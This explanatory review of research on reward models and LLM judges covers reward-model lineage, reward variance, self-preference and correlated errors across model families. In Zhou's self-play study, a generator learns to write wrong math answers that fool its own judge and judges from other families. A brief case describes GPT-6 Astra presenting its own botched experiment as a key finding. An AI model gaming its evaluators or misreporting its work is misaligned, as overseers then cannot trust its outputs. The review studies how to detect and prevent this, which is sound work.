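| Tülu 3 8B, final version | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
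| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine reward models started from a Tülu checkpoint and were trained on data that included the Tülu preferences. PPO used the prompts from those preferences too. The generators trained with these reward models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model didn't produce a better generator.

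The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest of all 17 on RewardBench 2 and had the best results in best-of-16. But in PPO they added only 0.4 to 2.3 points to the generator's average, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine Tülu-based ones. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's starting model. When the reward models were trained on both sets of preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, the Tülu-based one led to a score of 60.4 and the two Llama-based ones to 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tülu data alone, two Tülu-based reward models led to 59.5 and 60.3 and the Llama-based one to 56.4. Runs with identical settings differed by about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of three to six points. Still, the evidence comes from three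 reward models built on one starting model, and from one generator.

### What could not have caused the drop

All 17 reward models had the generator's tokenizer, so a difference in tokenization can't have caused the drop. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also share a base model, so the models weren't from distant families. A reward model doesn't have to start from the generator's exact checkpoint to avoid the drop. Two of the 17 started from the final version of Tülu 3 8B, which is two training stages after the generator, and the generators trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

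The tokenizer restriction also means that the experiment provides no evidence about reward models from other families. Malik and colleagues' most accurate small reward model, trained from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, scored 73.3 on the benchmark, but they didn't use it in PPO because it had a different tokenizer.

Unfamiliarity with the generator's style is also a poor explanation, at least for the start of training. In best-of-16, the Llama-based reward models selected better answers than the Tülu-based ones, and those answers came from the same generator that the Llama-based models later failed to train. They might have been less accurate on the training prompts than on the test prompts, or lost accuracy as PPO changed the generator's text.

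Reward models tend to favour text from models of their own lineage. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Tülu-based reward models ranked Tülu's answers higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and those likewise favoured answers from their own lineages. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull Tülu toward Llama's style without making its answers more accurate. But the preference was slight, and nobody has tested whether it affected PPO.

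The two reward models trained only on Skywork data added just 2.9 and 4.4 points, even though they started from the generator's own checkpoint. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differ from those used in PPO. But the Tülu data also include answers from the generator, Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the Skywork data include none. This may have made the two reward models less effective at training the generator, regardless of the prompts.

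Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model to train their own from the generator's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model. But a reward model from another lineage may catch errors that one from the generator's lineage would miss.

### Scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published three months before RewardBench 2, proposed a reason why an accurate reward model can train a generator badly. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of the generator's answers. If the generator's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the scores give it little to learn from, even if they rank the answers perfectly.

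Reward variance measures this spread. For a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{gen}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

where *y* is an answer drawn from the generator, *r* is the reward model's score and *r̄* is the average score over the generator's answers. The variance thus depends on both models. A reward model could separate one generator's typical answers widely and give almost identical scores to another's.

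Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training. Let *t* be the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by a chosen amount. Then

$$t\;\ge\;C\cdot\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies whether that reward is the reward model's score or the true quality the score is meant to measure. *C* depends on the size of the desired improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the generator's logits respond to changes in its parameters.

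The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update, shrinks toward zero with the variance. This alone doesn't guarantee slow training, because a small gradient could grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives also shrink, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

Suppose a generator has two equally likely answers to a prompt, and a reward model gives the worse one 0.2 and the better one 0.8. Each score is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.09. A second generator also has two equally likely answers, which the same reward model scores at 0.50 and 0.52. Their variance is 0.0001, which is 900 times smaller. The cube root of 900 is about 9.7, so the minimum training time is about ten times longer for the second generator, even though the reward model ranked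 both pairs correctly. This assumes that *C* is the same for both generators, which may not be true. Actual training could also take much longer than the minimum for either generator.

Best-of-2 would choose the better answer from each pair. More generally, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. This could explain why a reward model might do well in best-of-16 but badly in PPO.

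Multiplying the second pair's scores by 30 would give them the same variance as the first pair's. But training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends. GRPO rescales scores by dividing them by each group's standard deviation, and they report that their conclusions hold with GRPO too.

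### Why different generators can need different reward models

A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For any starting generator, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but trains arbitrarily slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains quickly. It gives one very good answer a much higher score than the rest, which it ranks backwards. Training therefore makes the good answer more probable, and the errors in ranking the others have little effect.

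The third theorem shows that how quickly a generator learns can depend on its match with the reward model. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives a high score only to A, the other only to B, and each gives all remaining answers the same low score. One generator often writes A and almost never B, and a second generator does the opposite. The first reward model trains the first generator quickly. Training the second generator with it can be arbitrarily slow, because that generator almost never writes A and nearly all its answers get the same low score. With the other reward model, the results are reversed. Razin and colleagues assume that both generators start with the same average quality, so the difference isn't due to one of them being better.

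### Experiments with Pythia and Llama

To test these ideas, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth, so "true quality" here means another model's score. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs generated by Pythia. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table's scores are on a common scale.

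| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, the standard used to measure quality. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the generator began to exploit their errors.

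After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on Pythia's answers and −0.51 on other models' answers, while an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models. The researchers designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which partly explains the negative figures. Among the five trained reward models, variance rose with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, so the results for those five don't establish which of the two produced the faster gains.

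In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 generators of up to 3B parameters. The reward models had started from Llama, Gemma and Tülu 2 models, so none shared a family with the Pythia generators. The reward model that most improved true quality differed between generators, as the third theorem suggests it could. Neither the most accurate reward model nor the one with the highest variance was always the best. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator, and training with it produced the largest gain in the reward model's own score, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

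### Does low variance explain the drop in PPO?

Low variance would fit the RewardBench 2 pattern of good results in best-of-16 and poor ones in PPO, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' finding but don't report the variance of their 17 reward models. They could have estimated it with little extra computation, because each model had already scored 16 answers per prompt from the same generator.

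A record of the rewards during training would also help. If low variance was the problem, both the Llama-based reward models' scores and the benchmark results should have risen slowly. If the scores rose quickly while the benchmark results stayed flat, the generator was probably exploiting the reward models' errors. Malik and colleagues don't report these scores either.

The theory also simplifies training by assuming exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on samples. The second and third theorems cover only tabular policies, in which every possible answer has its own parameter. In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the others. The first theorem does cover language models, but it gives a minimum training time, which can't show how well a particular run will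 do. The theorems also prove only that suitable pairs of models exist, not that reward models from another lineage usually have low variance. A distant reward model could just as well give the generator's answers more widely spread rewards.

### Choosing the model a reward model starts from

Developers who pick a starting model by benchmark accuracy can run into this problem. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5B to 10.3B parameters, all on the same small preference datasets, and measured their accuracy on the original RewardBench. Half of the 30 leading reward models on that benchmark in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were the most consistent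 alternatives.

The starting model's post-training also mattered. A reward model built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 83.2 and 84.2. Tülu's later training stages lowered the score to 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. On RewardBench 2, however, Malik and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was clearly the best of these starting points and that Tülu's later stages helped slightly. The two studies used different preference data and benchmarks, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

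Ahrabian and colleagues reported gains in ranking accuracy but trained no generators. In Malik and colleagues' matched runs, starting the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tülu 3 8B SFT raised its benchmark score by four to ten points but lowered the trained generator's average score by three to six. Searching over starting models is therefore safer for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, unless the search includes a short training run with the intended generator.

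### Giving the reward model access to the generator's internal state

Another approach adapts an existing reward model to the generator during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) introduced R2M, which gives the reward model the generator's hidden states as well as its text. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token it processes. They change as training changes the generator, so they carry information about the current generator that the text alone may not.

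R2M adds a small attention module that uses the reward model's hidden state at the last token to combine information from the generator's hidden states for the whole answer into one vector. The scoring layer receives a weighted average of this vector and the reward model's original state. The original state has all the weight at first and never less than 60% or 70%, depending on the generator. The module converts the generator's hidden states into the reward model's format, so the two models can have different sizes. Their tokenizers can also differ, because the module doesn't need to match individual tokens.

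After each update to the generator, R2M updates the reward model's attention module and scoring layer and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring of eight answers to the lowest-scoring one, without new labels from people or outside models.

Huang and colleagues tested R2M on two generators, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the same reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, for both. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares the generator's answers with reference answers. A correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

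| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| RLOO, frozen reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| RLOO, scoring layer updated | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

R2M worked across families, but with RLOO it added only 2.9 points for Qwen, compared with 6.1 for Llama. With GRPO, it added 3.1 and 6.1. The distance between families may explain the difference, but the Qwen generator was also less than half the size of the Llama one and was trained with a higher learning rate and less weight on the hidden states.

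Even the frozen Llama-based reward model raised Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval by 6.4 points, slightly more than it raised Llama's, so a reward model from another family can sometimes help in training. But AlpacaEval measures how highly an LLM judge rates an answer, while Malik and colleagues' nine benchmarks mostly have checkable results. On MT-Bench, a conversation test also graded by an LLM, training with the frozen reward model left Qwen's score at 6.4 and made its answers about 43% longer.

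The hidden states themselves seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, Llama's win rate fell to 25.4%, below the result with the frozen reward model. R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen's hidden states and to 78.6% with Llama's. However, the reward model's training labels come from its own scores. If it wrongly favours a certain kind of answer and such an answer scores highest in its group, the update will strengthen the error.

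Huang and colleagues also added an entropy term to the reward model's training, intended to widen the gaps between the scores in a group. The formula first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so the term doesn't directly penalize low reward variance. Scores of 0.50 and 0.52, for example, produce exactly the same value as 0.2 and 0.8. The term can change only the relative spacing of the scores, such as by making one answer stand out from seven similar ones. Even so, removing it lowered Llama's win rate by 2.2 points.

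None of these experiments isolates the effect of lineage, because both generators used the same reward model. Isolating it would require training one generator with several reward models that learned from the same data but started from different models, as Malik and colleagues did, and then adding R2M to each.

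## Whether a judge from another family makes different mistakes

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the reward models that trained the generator best shared its lineage. Yet some developers pick a judge from another family because they expect it to catch errors that one from the generator's own family would miss. They assume that a model tends to accept errors like its own and that models from other families make different errors.

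### What happens when a model judges its own family

Lu and colleagues tested the first premise with 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and science. Each judge read a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer. The proposed answer came from the judge itself, another model in its family or a model in a different family.

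They compared the judges by verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator's accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a\cdot\text{TPR}}{a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}-a$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong. Its precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. A judge that accepts only 10% of wrong answers lets through 4 instead of 12, which raises the gain to 33 points.

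The formula predicts the result of resampling exactly only if all the problems are equally hard for the generator. If the generator always solved 60 of 100 problems and never solved the other 40, the real gain from resampling would be zero. Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more, and the correlation strengthened as the number of attempts grew. So the measure is useful for comparing judges, though it can overstate how much a judge will help.

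Among the 21 post-trained models, the gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, slightly larger when it judged another model in its family, and largest when it judged a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

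Reasoning training widened this difference. Post-training improved the Qwen3 models' problem-solving by 35.4% on average and increased their gains as judges of other families, but it also made them accept more of their own and their relatives' wrong answers. One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they write, so the errors that remain are mostly ones their own checking missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

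Gains also varied by task, and were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving it. On questions of fact, a judge needs roughly the same knowledge as the generator, so a judge from another family can help only if it has knowledge the generator lacks.

Family may not fully explain these differences. A strong model solves the easy problems, so its wrong answers come mostly from hard ones, where any judge would struggle. That alone could make strong models look lenient toward their own work. The averages for other families also include many weak generators, which make more errors for a judge to remove. Finally, some of the pairs counted as cross-family share a lineage, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs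 of its R1 model.

Lu and colleagues also compared models by how similar their solutions were, instead of by family labels. They used a text-comparison model to convert the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the judge's gain also fell as similarity increased. The results were in the same direction when they measured similarity by the probability that the judge assigned to the generator's text.

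### Self-preference in stronger models

Researchers had documented a related bias in judgments of writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define self-preference as scoring one's own outputs above those of others when human annotators consider them equally good. Human ratings are needed because a model may simply write better than other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) warns that some earlier findings may partly reflect such differences in quality, although models' bias toward their own judgments and those of related models persists. Lu and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because their false-positive rates count only answers known to be wrong.

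Greater ability doesn't seem to remove self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more so.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, failed to notice an error in its own output. It ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This single case doesn't show whether a model from another family would have caught the mistake.

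### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two models can write in a similar style and still make different mistakes, so similar text is only indirect evidence of shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares models' mistakes directly. Its measure, CAPA, uses multiple-choice questions and adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

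CAPA starts with the observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>. This is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement for two unrelated models is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where *p̄*<sub>1</sub> and *p̄*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and *m* is the number of options. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

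$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with ten options. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.01, or 0.5. If they actually agree 60% of the time, CAPA is 0.2. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always choose the same option.

An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether the models are right or wrong on the same questions. Two models that fail on the same 30 questions out of 100 but never give the same wrong answer have an error consistency of 1, the maximum. Their CAPA is 0.4 if they are always certain of their answers. This difference matters for judging because a judge that would have given a different wrong answer still has a reason to reject the generator's answer.

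Goel and colleagues then had nine judges evaluate 39 models on 8,707 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They asked each question once with options, to compute CAPA and accuracy, and again without options, to get a written answer for the judge. The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the share of its answers that the judge accepted was 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got more of the multiple-choice questions right (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen).

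Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The bias toward similar models extended to other families, so leaving the judge's own family out of a comparison doesn't guarantee that the judge is neutral.

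Results from the same measure cast doubt on the premise that models from different families make different errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models trained from one another would not inflate the similarity. On both benchmarks they tried, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a judge from another family will be less independent as models improve.

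The cause of the trend is unclear. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to make models err differently. Goel and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and only on multiple-choice questions. They also point out that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes a judge's bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

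Goel and colleagues trained models of 7B to 9B parameters on labels written by models of 1B to 3B. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made less similar mistakes. Most of this correlation disappeared after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, but what remained was significant.

### Errors that also fool other families

Lu et al. and Goel et al. studied answers that nobody had optimized for a judge's approval. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the effect of training a model to win that approval. A Qwen3-4B model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Zhou used DPO to make accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, then ran a second round. This is a form of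 self-play, because one model both writes and judges the answers.

To keep accuracy low, Zhou suppressed the generator's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short, fixed format. Self-play raised the share of test answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's own training didn't cause the increase. On a sample of 128 test questions, a frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the generator's wrong answers from before self-play and 89% of those from after it. In a control run that rewarded answers matching the correct one, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate of accuracy hardly changed.

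Zhou then had the same answers graded by judges that were not used in training. The panel in the last row of the table accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it. The verifier gains in the table are calculated from Zhou's published rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After | Verifier gain before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator itself | 65% | 91% | 7 points | 1 point |
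| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% | 10 points | 2 points |

The training never used Llama's or Gemma's verdicts, yet both models accepted more of the wrong answers afterward. The new errors were therefore not tailored to one judge. The new wrong answers were neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

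Even before self-play, a judge from a different family gave little advantage. Llama's gain was only a point higher than the generator's own, and Gemma's was lower than the generator's. The best single judge was Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the generator's own family. Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers partly because it rejected more answers overall, including right ones. After self-play, it accepted only 65% of right answers, while the other three judges each accepted more than 90%.

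The panel's 55% comes from one training run, and the average over three runs was 65%. Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the training reward. On the smaller sample, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted then rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. For a Qwen3-14B judge that Zhou had kept out of the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

Using Llama instead of the self-judge as the only source of reward helped somewhat. After training, the judge's acceptance rate was 40 points above the true accuracy, compared with 61 points when Qwen judged itself. The improvement may be due more to Llama's strictness than to its coming from a different family.

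### Why a panel can share one weakness

Zhou offers a proof that adding judges can't solve the problem if they all respond to the same thing. It assumes that each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, *s*, and that each judge is at least as likely to accept an answer with a higher *s*. Apart from this shared influence, the judges decide independently. If *q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is the probability that judge *i* accepts a wrong answer of plausibility *s*, then for a panel that must be unanimous

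$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what it would be if the judges' errors were unrelated.

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half don't. Each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others, or 50% overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 51.2% of the plausible half and 0.8% of the rest, which averages 26%. If training then teaches the generator to make only plausible errors, all three judges will accept 51% of its wrong answers.

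Majority and weighted votes have the same weakness. Zhou proves that if an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, the panel's false-positive rate can't fall as the answers become more plausible. When every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

However, the assumption rules out the kind of judge that developers hope to find in another family, one that recognizes a wrong answer and rejects it however plausible it looks. The proof covers only panels on which no judge can do this. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges can.

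Zhou's data only partly fit this. After self-play, all three judges on the panel accepted 581 wrong answers (55%), compared with about 497 (47%) if their errors had been independent at the same individual rates. The judges' errors were thus correlated, but most of the failure came from how lenient the individual judges had become. Qwen and Gemma each accepted more than 90% of wrong answers, so the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

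The correlation was stronger in a test on code, where Zhou used programs from a 1.7B Qwen3 model with no self-play. The judges were that model, Qwen3-8B and Gemma. All three accepted the same 16.4% of the faulty programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Gemma, the only judge from another family, accepted 60% of the faulty programs, while the model that wrote them accepted 44.5% and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%.

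### Having the judge answer first

The remedy that worked best in these experiments kept the same judge model but changed its procedure. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem independently before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. After self-play, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted the generator's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the generator's answer throughout. With Llama as the judge, the same procedure gave a rate of 3.5%.

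The procedure also works if the judge never sees the generator's answer. In this setup, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set, both before and after self-play. Although it was the same model as the generator, it was a far better judge than any of the models from other families that scored the answers directly.

Zhou explains this with a simple limit. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the generator's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

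$$\text{FPR}\;\le\;1-\text{judge's accuracy}$$

The accuracy here is the judge's own on the problems the generator got wrong, which may be harder than average. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when working alone, so the limit was about 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower because the judge seldom made exactly the same mistake as the generator. The 71.9% under the earlier instruction is about ten times the limit, and Zhou takes it as evidence that the visible answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

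Some of the drop from 71.9% to 1.2% may come from the judge reasoning more, whether or not it was also less influenced by the answer in front of it. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens and had to return its scores in a fixed format. When Zhou required a similar format from the same model as a generator, it solved only about a fifth of the test problems. When it answered each problem before judging, it was right 97% of the time, so it evidently had room to work the problems out.

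The code experiment supports this reading because its ordinary judge also had thousands of tokens to reason with. The 1.7B generator wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the software kept one that the judge accepted. Zhou measured how far the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, answering first reduced this excess from 38 points to 23, a much smaller improvement. Programs are also harder to compare than numbers, since two correct ones can look quite different.

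Answering first can even hurt if the judge can't solve the problem. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the excess rose from 59 points to 64, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B, at 23 points, so ability beyond that level didn't help here.

The limit also suggests a better reason to choose a judge from another family, which is that its wrong answers may match the generator's less often. Suppose a judge that answers first gets 30% of the problems the generator missed wrong too. If half of its wrong answers match the generator's, it accepts 15% of the generator's errors. If only a tenth match, it accepts 3%. CAPA measures this kind of overlap, so it could help developers choose between two equally able judges. Zhou's experiments don't test this, because Qwen3-4B solved the GSM8K problems so reliably that there was little overlap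 to reduce.

Zhou also used the judge's independent solution as the training reward. Over three runs of self-play, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test samples. The method therefore prevented the inflated verdicts, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

### How narrow the experiment was

Zhou chose a setting that would expose the problem. Qwen3-4B solves most of GSM8K, an easy benchmark, when it can reason in writing, but Zhou suppressed its reasoning in the main experiment and its accuracy was only 20%. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the excess could reach 80 points, and self-play produced 74. With written reasoning on a variant of the same benchmark, accuracy was 84% before training and the excess was only 9 points afterward. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model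 was already 89% truthful, the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

Even in the exposed setting, the result appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge. In those three runs, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, with no change in accuracy. When a Qwen3-4B judge reviewed the answers from two of them, its acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from 35% to more than 60%. On an unaffected run, it stayed near 31%.

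The wording of the judge's instructions could matter more than the model family the judge comes from. Zhou had Llama select among the 16 programs in the code experiment, once with strict instructions and once with lenient ones. The share of chosen programs that Llama accepted was 11 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests under the strict instructions, and 72 points higher under the lenient ones.

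## Judges that know less or can do less than the generator

Having the judge solve each problem before grading it worked well in Zhou's main experiment because the judge could solve nearly all of the problems. Developers can't always count on having such a judge, because the one used to train a new model is often an older or smaller model, and even a strong judge has gaps in its knowledge.

A judge can fall short in three ways. It may lack a fact. For example, if it never learned the capital of South Vietnam, it can't work out by reasoning whether "Saigon" is right. It may know every relevant fact but be unable to solve the problem, for instance because it makes mistakes in long calculations. Or it may be weaker overall, scoring lower than the generator across a broad range of tasks. One shortcoming doesn't imply the others, since a weaker judge can know something that the generator gets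 wrong, and a stronger judge can still lack a particular fact.

### When checking is easier than solving

The usual argument for a weaker judge is that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. The standard example is Sudoku, one of the tasks on which Lu and colleagues found larger gains from a judge. To check a completed grid, a judge only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once.

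*Mind the Gap* (2024) tested this on 288 Sudoku puzzles with 4×4 grids. Some models raised their accuracy by 50% to 300% by checking their own solutions, a larger gain than on mathematics. Smaller models didn't improve, although most models did on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where checking has less of an advantage over solving. The paper's tentative explanation is that training text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular judge to check.

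The argument is much weaker for recalled facts, which have no steps to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found no advantage for checking answers over producing them on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. In its own experiments with invented facts, models checked facts better than they recalled them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. So a judge can sometimes recognize an answer it couldn't have produced, but developers can't rely on this for any given fact.

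### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's ability to answer a question matters when it grades answers to that question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with correct reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

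The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when choosing between one right and one wrong response, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, for example, 90% agreement is a kappa of 0.8.

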